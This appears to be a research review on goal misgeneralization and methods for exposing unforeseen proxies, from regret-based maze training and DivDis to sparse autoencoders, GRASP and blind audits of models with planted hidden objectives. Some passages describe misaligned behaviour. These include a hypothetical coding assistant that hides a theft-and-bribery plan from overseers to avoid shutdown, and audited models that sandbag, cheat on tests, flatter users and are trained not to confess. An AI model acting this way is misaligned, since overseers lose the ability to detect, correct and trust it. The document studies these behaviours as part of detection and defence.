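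Let $R$ be the intended goal and $\tilde R$ the proxy. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. It is distinguishing, with constant $C$, if some policy that is best for the proxy falls more than $C$ short of the highest possible reward under the intended goal. Distinguishing levels make up a share $\alpha$ of the training levels and a larger share $\beta$ of the levels the agent meets after training. The dangerous case has $\alpha$ close to zero and $\beta$ close to one.

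Ordinary training searches for the policy with the highest average reward over the training levels. It rarely finds the exact optimum, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume only that it finds some policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average. Their Theorem 1 shows that, for rewards scaled between 0 and 1, if $\alpha\leq\varepsilon$, at least one policy that meets this standard pursues the proxy perfectly after training and falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best average reward available then.

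The proof uses a policy that always pursues the proxy. This policy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average training loss is at most $\alpha$, which is within the permitted error. Suppose 1% of training levels are distinguishing and training stops within 0.02 of the best average. The policy ignores the intended goal but loses at most 0.01 on average, so it is within the permitted error. If every later level is distinguishing with $C=0.9$, it then loses more than 0.9.

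The alternative is to choose the policy whose regret is smallest on the worst possible mixture of levels $\Lambda$:

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\Lambda}G^R(\pi;\Lambda).$$

Theorem 2 states that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best average reward under the intended goal, whatever mixture of levels it meets after training. A policy that plays every level perfectly has no regret anywhere, so the minimum is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every mixture. The bound does not depend on the share $\alpha$. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that only policies within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum come within $\varepsilon$ of the best average reward on every possible mixture.

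Theorem 1 shows that ordinary training can accept a policy with the wrong goal, but whether training finds such a policy depends on inductive bias. Theorem 2 nearly assumes its conclusion, since a policy with little regret everywhere has little regret after training. The hard part is finding the levels where regret is high, and only experiments can show whether a real search finds them.

### One maze, step by step

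One of their environments is a maze on a 13 by 13 grid, where about a quarter of the squares are walls. A mouse earns a point for reaching the cheese, and each step of delay multiplies its value by 0.999. If the shortest path to the cheese takes $d$ steps, the best possible reward is $0.999^{d-1}$. In nearly all training mazes, the cheese is in the top left corner. Suppose the mouse has learned to go to that corner and stay there.

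| Maze | Best possible reward | Mouse's reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner, 20 steps away | 0.981 | 0.981 | 0 |
| Cheese elsewhere, 10 steps away | 0.991 | 0 | 0.991 |
| Cheese behind walls, out of reach | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A program called the *adversary* stores up to 4,096 levels with the highest regret. The maze with the cheese elsewhere goes to the top of its list. The mouse then trains on that maze repeatedly, getting no reward for standing in the corner, until it learns to reach the cheese and its regret there falls. The adversary only compares regret values, so nobody has to give it the concept of a corner.

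The adversary selects for high regret and not simply for low reward, because agents also get low reward in mazes where the cheese is unreachable. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried selecting for low reward, in most runs about 80% of the stored mazes were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of the ordinary training mazes. The resulting agents did badly even when the cheese was in the corner.

The adversary needs the best possible reward to calculate regret, and in these small mazes a shortest-path algorithm can compute it exactly. Most real tasks have no such method, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested an estimate, the highest reward the agent has ever earned in that level. This estimate can fail when it is most needed. If the mouse has never reached the cheese in the second maze, the estimated best reward and the estimated regret are both zero, which gives the adversary no reason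 to keep the maze.

### Results in three environments

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ordinary training, which draws levels at random from a fixed mixture, with two kinds of adversary. The simpler one, PLR, can only store and replay levels that the random draw has produced. ACCEL also makes edited copies of stored levels. In the main experiments, its edits could add or remove walls or move the mouse, but could not move the cheese away from the corner, so ACCEL could make more distinguishing levels only after the random draw had produced one.

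The table gives the share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed before it produced agents with the intended goal.

| Environment | Intended goal | Proxy | Share needed by ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Go to the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

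In the last environment, a mouse needs one key to open each chest. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is sensible. The distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that collects every key wastes time. Making 2% of training levels distinguishing ones was enough in CoinRun, but would have been too little here and in the corner maze.

Regret-based training usually needed a much smaller share of distinguishing levels. In the corner maze, all versions worked when that share was 1%. ACCEL with exact regret worked in all three environments at every positive share tested, down to 1 in 100,000. At the settings Abdel Sadek and colleagues report, a run in the corner maze draws roughly 1.5 million levels, so about 16 of them would have the cheese outside the corner. Ordinary training would also include about 16 such mazes, but they would have almost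 no effect on the average reward, whereas the adversary in regret-based training keeps and copies them.

Longer ordinary training was not a good substitute for regret-based methods. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended it from 200 million steps to 1.5 billion on the dish task, which gradually fixed the failure when 1 level in 1,000 was distinguishing. At lower shares, the extra training helped less and less, and the results were still worse than those of most regret-based methods after 200 million steps.

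Results in the dish task also depended heavily on inductive bias. In the main experiments, the mouse's input repeated the dish's position six times and gave the cheese's position once, which made the dish easier to learn from. When the input gave each position once, even ordinary training was fairly reliable at small shares. Extra copies of the dish's position made ordinary training much more likely to fail but hardly affected the regret-based methods. This kind of search may therefore be most useful when the proxy is easier to learn than the goal, which is also when Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies.

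The search was not always thorough. For one maze layout, Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested agents on 122 possible positions of the cheese. Agents trained with stronger methods got the cheese in more of them, but some agents still failed at certain positions, which a good average can hide.

The clearest failure was in the keys and chests task, where ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training. When a level has only three chests, an agent is unlikely to open many of them by chance, so the highest reward it had earned was often far below the best possible one. The distinguishing levels therefore seemed to leave little room for improvement, and the adversary chose other levels instead. ACCEL's greater freedom made the problem worse, because it could fill its store with copies of the wrong levels. The problem disappeared with exact regret, so better estimates might solve it, but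 exact regret is not available in complicated tasks.

### What the search has to start with

None of these adversaries required anyone to name the proxy in advance, so this is the most direct answer to the objection so far. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that training can include levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal, and that the reward is correct in those levels.

The results at a share of zero illustrate the first assumption. When no training level had the cheese outside the corner and no edit could move it, the adversary could not find any distinguishing levels, and the agents learned the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues then gave ACCEL an edit that put the cheese in a random place. With this edit, the adversary filled its store with distinguishing levels, and the agents learned the intended goal even though the original training levels included no such levels.

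The designers had to build a maze generator that could change the position of the cheese, but they did not have to suspect that the agent might learn to seek the corner. Varying the cheese's position is an obvious choice for a maze. For an assistant that arranges Alice's social life, the simulator would need to be able to produce a pandemic, and a designer who never thought of one might leave it out. Still, requiring a rich simulator is a weaker demand than requiring a list of proxies. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest using learned models to generate environments, and such a model might produce a pandemic that nobody had requested. They also argue that the adversary should improve as AI does, since a more capable system will be better at finding situations with high regret.

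Regret-based training can also work when the distinguishing levels cover only some of the possible cheese positions. In another test in the corner maze, these levels placed the cheese only within a small square around the corner. Ordinary training did badly for every size of square. The regret-based methods found and multiplied the distinguishing levels, and some of the resulting agents could find cheese anywhere in the maze.

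The assumption about reward may be harder to meet. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether this is a failure depends on whether the designers wanted lines or yellow things, and the training was consistent with both. An adversary could generate this maze, but it could not calculate the regret until someone had decided what counts as success.

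In a game, the scoring rule usually determines the right reward even in a strange new situation. For an assistant trained on human ratings, someone has to judge each such situation, and people make mistakes. If raters wrongly penalise good behaviour in some situation, an agent that behaves well there will appear to have high regret, and the adversary will keep selecting that situation for training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in such unusual cases, and leave the problem to future work.

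Their guarantee also weakens when the agent cannot see the whole level. Suppose two situations look identical to the assistant, but Alice wants a restaurant in one and a video call in the other. No policy can get both right, so some regret is unavoidable. The adversary may keep choosing such pairs, and the agent then has no incentive to reduce smaller regret in other situations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to a refined version of the method that could address this.

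### Asking a language model what could go wrong

A language model may be able to suggest the missing variation. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) trained a mouse in Langosco and colleagues' corner maze and paused two-thirds of the way through training. They gave GPT-4 a description of the task and samples of the mouse's behaviour, and asked in which settings the mouse might fail to reach the cheese. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 pointed out that training did not distinguish the cheese from its location.

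This is encouraging, because nobody had told GPT-4 about the proxy. But in the example answer that Nait El Barj and Sautory print, the location of the cheese is one of eight suggestions, alongside moving walls, irregular mazes and fake cheeses. Someone would have to test all eight to learn which one mattered. The corner maze had also been public for some time, so it might have been in GPT-4's training data.

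Nait El Barj and Sautory then put the mouse in mazes with the cheese in random places and had GPT-4 compare 1,800 pairs of its attempts. GPT-4 could solve only 10% of mazes itself but could tell whether a given path reached the cheese 77% of the time. They trained a reward model on these comparisons and used it to finish training the mouse in the original mazes. They varied the size of the region where the cheese could appear in those mazes, and for seven sizes the mouse found cheese in new places more often. The method did not help at size 1, because going to the corner and going to the cheese were still the same behaviour in the training mazes, so a reward model that favoured the cheese would also reward a mouse that sought the corner.

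### Keeping several explanations and asking a person

All the methods so far produce one policy and try to correct it. Another approach is to learn several explanations of the training data, find a case where they disagree, and ask a person which answer is right. The person only has to judge that particular case, without naming a proxy in advance.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, developed such a method, DivDis, for classifiers. It trains one network with several final layers, called *heads*, each of which gives its own answer. The method needs labelled training images and a separate set of unlabelled images from the setting where people will use the classifier. It minimises

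$$\sum_i L(f_i)+\lambda_1\sum_{i\neq j}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i,\hat y_j)\,\big\|\,p(\hat y_i)\,p(\hat y_j)\big)+\lambda_2\sum_i L_{\text{reg}}(f_i).$$

The first term makes every head $f_i$ fit the labelled images. The middle term, calculated on the unlabelled images, is zero when one head's predictions $\hat y_i$ give no information about another's. The last term stops a head from predicting the same label for every unlabelled image. Lee and colleagues penalise dependence between heads rather than simply rewarding disagreement, because a head that always predicted the opposite of another would disagree with it completely while using the same feature.

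Suppose every waterbird in the training images is on water and every landbird is on land. One head may learn to classify by the bird and the other by the background, since both fit the training labels perfectly. DivDis then picks the unlabelled images on which the heads differ most, such as a duck on a lawn, for a person to label. The head with the most correct answers becomes the classifier.

Lee and colleagues tested this by removing every exception from the bird photographs used for training. Two heads trained with DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary pair of networks. Choosing the better of two ordinary networks in the same way gave 36.0%, because both had learned much the same thing. DivDis with 4 extra labels did better than two other methods with 128. On images that each joined a handwritten digit to a picture of a vehicle, a single label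 was enough to identify the better head.

This fits Lin and colleagues' theorem that pooled data alone cannot identify the stable features. DivDis leaves the choice open until a person supplies the missing information, and it selects the cases where that information will be most useful. It also worked at a larger scale, on a tumour dataset with about 456,000 labelled images. It reached 90.4% accuracy on images from a hospital absent from the labelled data, compared with 86.7% for the best other method.

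DivDis uses roughly twice as much computation per training step as ordinary training, which is often acceptable. A more serious limitation is that it needs unlabelled images in which the cues conflict. Lee and colleagues used a validation set that already contained waterbirds on land. If every unlabelled image had shown the usual background, the heads could not have learned to rely on different cues. Images collected from actual use may include such conflicts without anyone planning for them, but only once the conflicts have started to occur.

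Results were also weaker on the blond-hair task, where worst-group accuracy was 55.0%. Just Train Twice did worse than this without group labels, but far better when group labels were used to choose its settings. The number of heads may matter too. If both the background and a watermark matched the label perfectly, two heads could learn one each and neither would learn the bird. Lee and colleagues used two heads in most of their experiments, although on a simple problem with points in a plane, 20 heads together covered the whole range of dividing lines that fitted the data.

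Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea to an agent in *CoinRun*. They trained it on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then let it explore 50 levels with the coin elsewhere and no reward. Their algorithm, ACE, used the images from these levels to form two hypotheses about what earns reward, which turned out to correspond to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. A person could then choose the correct hypothesis by comparing one typical image for each. The agent trained further with the chosen hypothesis as its reward.

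They tested the agents on 50,000 new levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing both hypotheses equally | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one choice by a person | 71.70% |

Always moving right is an important comparison because an agent that does so often hits the coin by accident. Ordinary training beat this rule by only 3.63 percentage points, while training with one human choice beat it by 16.20. Armstrong and colleagues also show the agent trained with that choice turning back for a coin that the ordinary agent ignored, which supports their claim that its goal had changed.

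Their further claim to have solved the CoinRun problem is too strong. The agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels, and they give no score for an agent trained on correct rewards in these levels, so it is hard to tell how many of the misses came from poor play. ACE is proprietary, so the result is hard for others to check. Like DivDis, ACE needed examples from the new setting before it could offer the right choice.

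The agent that pursued both hypotheses improved without a human choosing between them. This works in CoinRun because the agent can both get the coin and reach the end. It would help less when the hypotheses conflict. During a pandemic, for example, Alice's assistant cannot both book a restaurant and keep Alice away from restaurants.

### Asking for help when something looks unfamiliar

If developers cannot produce the revealing situation before release, the agent could recognise it when it occurs and ask what to do. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained one agent on levels where the coin was always at the end, and an expert on levels where the coin was in random places. The first agent then played the random levels and could let the expert choose its action at any step.

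The agent asked for help when it was unsure which action to take. Trinh and colleagues tried five measures of uncertainty, such as whether the probability of its preferred action fell below a threshold. With each measure, the agent did better than it did without help, even when it asked rarely. But it usually asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. It passed the coin confidently and became uncertain only when the level did not end. In a game this wastes some time, but an assistant that asks only after sending a message or spending money asks too late to prevent the mistake.

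They next tried a tool for detecting unusual observations, which should have reacted to a coin in the middle of the level. It did better with the agent's internal representation of the scene than with the raw image, in which the coin takes up very few pixels. But an agent that made the same number of requests for help at random moments clearly beat the uncertainty measures and roughly matched the detector, which makes both sets of results look much weaker. Random requests probably worked because many came early in the level, when the expert could still guide the agent to the coin.

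To see how much better a good rule could be, Trinh and colleagues used the random levels to train two rules for when to ask for help. Developers could not do this for a situation they had not foreseen. Both rules did far better than every other method. With the rule based on the image, the agent asked for help in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. With the rule based only on the agent's internal representation, it asked in 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it. Under this second rule, the agent asked near ledges, where help happened to be useful because coins often lay on them.

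Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal representation does not include the coin at all, which would mean the agent cannot detect that the coin is in the wrong place. Their conclusion agrees with Langosco and colleagues' finding that a visible coin made no difference to the critic's estimates. During training the agent could earn every reward without looking at the coin, so it did not need to learn to recognise one.

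The burden of asking is also uncertain. Trinh and colleagues measure it as the share of steps on which the agent asks, and leave open how burdensome each request would be, because this varies so much between uses. The expert was another agent that answered instantly and had trained on exactly these levels. A person supervising an assistant would be slower and might not know the right action either.

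In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) study the same approach mathematically for mistakes that cannot be undone. At each step $t$, the agent sees a situation $x_t$ and takes an action $y_t$. The chance that no catastrophe follows is $\mu(x_t,y_t)$. The agent tries to maximise the product of these chances over all steps, so one disastrous action can ruin the whole run. It may ask a mentor what to do, and it aims to become nearly as safe as the mentor.

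Plaut and colleagues assume that if the mentor calls an action safe in one situation, it is probably safe in similar situations. The agent can then reuse old advice and ask only about cases unlike any it has seen. Nobody has to name a proxy, but the agent needs a measure of similarity that reflects what matters. Alice's assistant might treat a request for dinner with friends in April 2020 as almost the same as one from the year before. The assistant would ask about the difference only if its measure of similarity took the pandemic into account.

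## Experiments on looking inside models

If the intended goal and a proxy have led to the same behaviour in every case so far, the behaviour cannot show which one a model has learned. The computation behind it may still differ, so researchers who could read that computation might find a proxy they had not thought of before a case arises in which the two goals lead to different behaviour.

In the most dangerous cases, a model's computation should contain signs of deception that developers could look for. Shah and colleagues imagine a coding assistant that was meant to write useful changes to programs but instead learned to get people to click "merge", the button that accepts a change. For a long time, writing useful changes is the best way to get clicks. Later the assistant works out that it could steal money and bribe people to click, and it hides this plan because its overseers would shut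 it down. To do so, it must represent somewhere in its computation that the overseers would object. A tool that could read this would let developers penalise the deception or choose a different model.

This argument applies only to systems that deceive. Trinh and colleagues concluded that their CoinRun agent's internal representation did not include the coin at all. Such an agent still contains a proxy, but because it does not represent the coin, nothing inside it marks the proxy as unwanted or running past the coin as a mistake. Shah and colleagues warn that penalising what the tools detect may produce a model that deceives the tools as well.

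### Explanations of image classifiers

In *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether common explanation tools reveal a shortcut that the user does not know about. They trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In some training sets, they marked every image of one class with a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. They counted a classifier as a shortcut model if adding the mark to other images changed its answer to the marked class more than 85% of the time. They counted it as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time for every mark.

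Some tools produce a heatmap, which scores each pixel by its effect on the model's answer. Adebayo and colleagues used a standard index of visual similarity to compare heatmaps. On this index, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is strong. The table gives results for the simplest heatmaps of hand X-rays.

| Comparison | Hospital tag | Blurred background |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model's heatmap of a marked image, and an ideal heatmap showing only the mark | 0.65 | 0.21 |
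| Shortcut model and normal model, both on a marked image | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Shortcut model and normal model, both on an unmarked image | 0.37 | 0.28 |

Someone who already suspected the tag could check a tagged X-ray and see the tag highlighted in the heatmap. The blur did not show up clearly even with this kind of check. False alarms were also common. Heatmaps from normal models, which ignored the tag, had a similarity of 0.56 to the ideal heatmap, not far below the 0.65 for models that relied on the tag.

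Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps of unmarked images do not reveal an unknown shortcut. Their figure of 0.37 does not clearly support this, because it indicates only weak similarity, which means the two models' heatmaps did differ. But a person inspecting a single model has no normal model to compare it with and does not know what difference to look for.

Another kind of tool measures how much a model's answer depends on a concept, which the user defines by collecting example images. It gave fewer false alarms and detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when the user tested for them, but not on the blur. When Adebayo and colleagues tested only for reliance on the parts of the hand that a radiologist would examine, the results did not differ significantly between shortcut models and normal models.

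They also ranked the training images by their influence on a model's answer. For a tagged X-ray, a shortcut model's ranking contained more tagged images, but a user would see this only if they thought to test a tagged X-ray. The share of top-ranked images from the correct class, a common quality check, was higher for shortcut models than for normal ones, which could give users false confidence.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). These are the median ratings for classifiers that relied on a shortcut.

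| Explanation | People not told of possible shortcuts | People told of possible shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test | 3 | 2 |
| Ranking of training images | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people more doubtful, but the only people who rejected the model were those who knew about the possible shortcuts and were given the concept test. Software that proposes its own concepts might remove the need to know the shortcuts in advance. One such method, ACE, cuts images into segments and treats each group of similar segments as a concept. When Adebayo and colleagues tried the segmentation step, it isolated the tag in only 25% of examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

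The explanations may contain more information than people can see. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replaced the human user with a trained classifier. Their images showed simple shapes, and the planted shortcut was a small square, a stripe or random noise. For each shortcut, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained the classifier to tell the two kinds apart, using explanations from 70 models of each kind, and tested it on the remaining 30 of each. Random guessing would score 50%.

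| Explanation | Flat shapes: square | Flat shapes: stripe | Flat shapes: noise | 3D shapes: square | 3D shapes: stripe | 3D shapes: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 79.9% | 83.1% | 71.7% | 100% | 99.6% | 98.7% |
| Influential training images | 88.7% | 88.1% | 79.5% | 67.5% | 86.7% | 70.3% |
| Extracted concepts | 71.5% | 70.7% | 74.4% | 59.5% | 72.0% | 56.9% |

With heatmaps of the 3D shapes, the classifier was at least 98% accurate even for images that lacked the shortcut and came from unrelated classes. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in these heatmaps that would alert a person.

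This shows that the explanations can contain traces of an unknown shortcut, but it does not yet give developers a way to find one. The classifier learned from 70 models that all had the same planted shortcut, so someone had to name the shortcut before building the classifier. Cardozo and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each shortcut, so their results do not show whether one trained on squares would detect a stripe.

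### Sparse autoencoders

Language models offer more to read. As a model processes a word, each layer produces a long list of numbers called an *activation*. A single number in the list rarely has a clear meaning. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

$$x=\sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i+b+\epsilon(x).$$

Here $x$ is the activation, each $v_i$ is a direction called a *feature*, and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is present. The term $b$ is the same for every input, and $\epsilon(x)$ is the part of the activation that the dictionary doesn't capture. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises having many features active at once. A person can interpret a feature by reading the passages where it is strongest. Nobody has to choose the features in advance, so this approach is more promising than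 concept tests for unforeseen proxies.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used sparse autoencoders to remove a shortcut from a classifier that guesses whether a biography describes a professor or a nurse. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. Reweighting could do nothing here, because there were no female professors or male nurses to give more weight to. Their method, called SHIFT, has four steps:

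1. Estimate how much the classifier's performance on the training data would change if each feature were set to zero, and keep the features with large effects.
2. Have a person read examples for each of these features and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same data without them.

Marks and colleagues built the classifier on a small language model. It depended on 67 features, 55 of which they judged irrelevant, including some that promote words associated with women. They tested the result on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The table's middle column shows how often the classifier's answers matched gender, so 50% means the answers no longer depended on gender.

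| Method | Correct profession | Answer matches gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Removing the 55 features most linked to gender in balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Training on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT nearly matched training on balanced data, although it used no biographies of female professors or male nurses. This result is the best evidence so far that people can find a shortcut inside a model when no training example exposes it. As in DivDis, a person supplies the information missing from the data.

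However, Marks and colleagues built the dataset themselves, so they knew gender was the shortcut when they judged the features. In principle, SHIFT does not require that knowledge, since the judge only has to recognise irrelevant features, but the experiment does not show how well someone who did not know the shortcut would do.

Results from an older tool, *FIND*, give some reason for doubt. Its users read summaries of a text classifier's features and switched off those that seemed irrelevant. *FIND* (2020) reports that this reduced gender bias in classifying biographies but increased it on two datasets of abusive comments, where crowd workers' judgments led to the removal of 12 of 30 features on average. Many of the features responded to phrases that were both abusive and related to gender, so it was hard to judge whether they were relevant. Bias fell on nearly every measure when one annotator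 disabled all features involving gender words, but following that rule requires naming the shortcut. Sparse autoencoders should separate such mixtures better, though not perfectly.

Later work has mostly used SHIFT to measure how cleanly an autoencoder separates a known signal. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) automates the judgment with either a language model or a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the shortcut. *SAEBench* (2025) uses a probe trained on gender to choose the features. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) introduces a faster method that needs fewer features than SHIFT, but the gender features were still picked by hand. These versions are useful for comparing autoencoders, but a probe trained on gender will not find a shortcut nobody has thought of.

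An autoencoder's dictionary may also lack a feature for the proxy. Marks and colleagues' autoencoders did not capture 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) shows that autoencoders specialised in rare concepts can recover some features that a general one misses, but someone has to choose which concepts they specialise in.

### Removing unwanted directions during fine-tuning

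SHIFT edits a classifier after it has learned a shortcut. In 2025, Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which tries to stop a language model from learning a shortcut during *fine-tuning* (further training on a specific task). During fine-tuning, CAFT removes the directions that represent an unwanted concept from the model's activations, so the model has to learn the task without them.

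Models fine-tuned to write insecure code also start giving harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) compare CAFT's published results on this effect with those of their own method, GRASP. The task was to write insecure code, so a higher task score means more code with security flaws.

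| Method | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT with principal component analysis | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT with a sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| GRASP, three passes through the data | 0.0% | 92.3% |

CAFT greatly reduced the side effect but also somewhat reduced performance on the task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues object that it needs labels for the unwanted concept. Someone has to recognise which directions represent misbehaviour, and nobody expected insecure code to have this effect until researchers discovered it.

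GRASP does without such labels. It fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way and examines $\Delta W$, the change that this makes to each of many weight matrices. It finds the input direction $v$ and the output direction $u$ along which the change is largest. It then discards the fine-tuned model and starts again, this time removing that component from every training gradient $g$:

$$g\leftarrow g-\langle g,uv^{\top}\rangle\,uv^{\top}.$$

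The model keeps whatever it already knew along those directions but cannot learn to rely on them more.

This works if the side effect is the dominant change. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues assume that every example pushes the model towards the unwanted trait along the same directions, while the task's own effect is spread over many. Let $s$ be the average strength of the push towards the trait, $t$ the strength of the push towards the task, and $r$ the number of directions over which the task is spread. With enough data, they prove that the match between the directions found and the true ones is at least

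$$1-\frac{2t}{s\sqrt r},$$

where 1 would be a perfect match. If the trait's push is four times as strong as the task's and the task is spread over 16 directions, the match is at least 0.875. If the trait's push is only half as strong as the task's, the bound is zero and guarantees nothing.

GRASP also did well on less artificial data. Fine-tuning a model on right-leaning financial advice from Reddit raised its chance of giving right-leaning answers on other political topics by 13.7 percentage points. With GRASP, the increase was 6.1 points, and the financial advice was better.

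GRASP comes closer than CAFT to finding an unforeseen proxy. Like EIIL, though, it relies on a guess about what a proxy looks like, in this case whatever fine-tuning changed most. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues chose datasets where this guess was plausible, and they suggest inspecting the directions before deciding whether to remove them. A subtle proxy that is consistent with the task, such as always booking restaurants, might not be among the largest changes.

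The protection from naming a direction can also weaken as training continues. When Gilligan-Lee and colleagues used labelled answers to find the direction, misaligned answers fell to 0.6% after one pass through the data but rose to 3.3% after two. They attribute the rise to the model learning new directions that serve the same purpose.

### Blind audits

A stricter test is to plant a behaviour in a model and ask investigators who do not know what it is to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two such exercises from 2025. In one, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, three of four human teams discovered that a model's hidden objective was to exploit the system that scored it. In the other, investigators who could use only the models' inputs and outputs failed to identify models that deliberately underperformed. Human teams cannot repeat an audit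 once they know the answer, so more recent work uses AI investigators.

*AuditBench* contains 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russian interests or cheating on programming tests. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with invented documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025, questioned each model and made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right. The table shows some of the 13 sets of tools the researchers compared.

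| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Another model writes many texts for the audited model to continue | 58.0% |
| Another model sets up many chats in which the audited model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Another model writes the openings of many answers for the audited model to complete | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
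| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools do not look inside the model. Tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate only in the easiest cases, from 40.2% to 46.9%. In those cases, the models had been trained on documents and had received the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, these tools lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. These results are evidence against relying on current internal tools, although a more capable investigator would probably use them better.

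These tools helped the investigator find one behaviour, though a method that didn't involve looking inside the model worked more often. Some of the models opposed AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. In one version, the investigator found this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government. When another model wrote openings for the answers, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts.

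The investigator often had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. For the models that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code, but did not check whether the model was writing answers that worked only for the tests. In another case, Petri's reports described a model that grew increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, and the investigator mistook this for flattery. Making models "more honest" also led them to admit to misbehaviour they had not learned, which misled the investigator.

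What Petri finds depends on what people ask it to look for. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes it as a system that invents scenarios and holds long conversations to test hypotheses specified by researchers. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it with its 106 standard instructions, many of which concern high-stakes sabotage. In 64 attempts to identify models that deferred to mistaken users, the investigator succeeded 41 times with Petri's reports and 17 times without them. But when the models withheld information to protect animals, it succeeded in only 37 of 64 attempts with the reports, compared with 60 without them. The reports drew its attention to the scenarios that Petri covered and away from others.

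Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, trained language models to overdiagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, treat young patients too aggressively or prescribe low doses to Asian patients. An AI investigator audited 163 models, three times each. It found the racial bias most easily and the age bias least easily. Tools that examine activations helped the investigator find the racial bias, but changing activations to encourage honesty made it worse at finding the age bias.

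With chat alone, success correlated strongly (0.79 across models) with whether a model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning. A bias that a model acts on but never writes down is therefore harder to find, and an unforeseen proxy could easily be one.

### Whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones

These success rates may overstate how easily auditors would find a goal that arose by itself. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's representations, while a goal that develops over a long training run may be more diffuse. Some of their models were also trained on thousands of documents describing the models' own behaviour, and these were easier to audit than the models trained on conversations. A model that learns a proxy from ordinary feedback has no such description to repeat.

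The investigators also had help that real auditors would lack. Every model in *AuditBench* had a planted behaviour, and wrong guesses were not penalised. An investigator who made ten guesses about a model with nothing wrong would produce ten false alarms. In the medical audits, Wang and colleagues began by showing the investigator ten answers that contained the bias.

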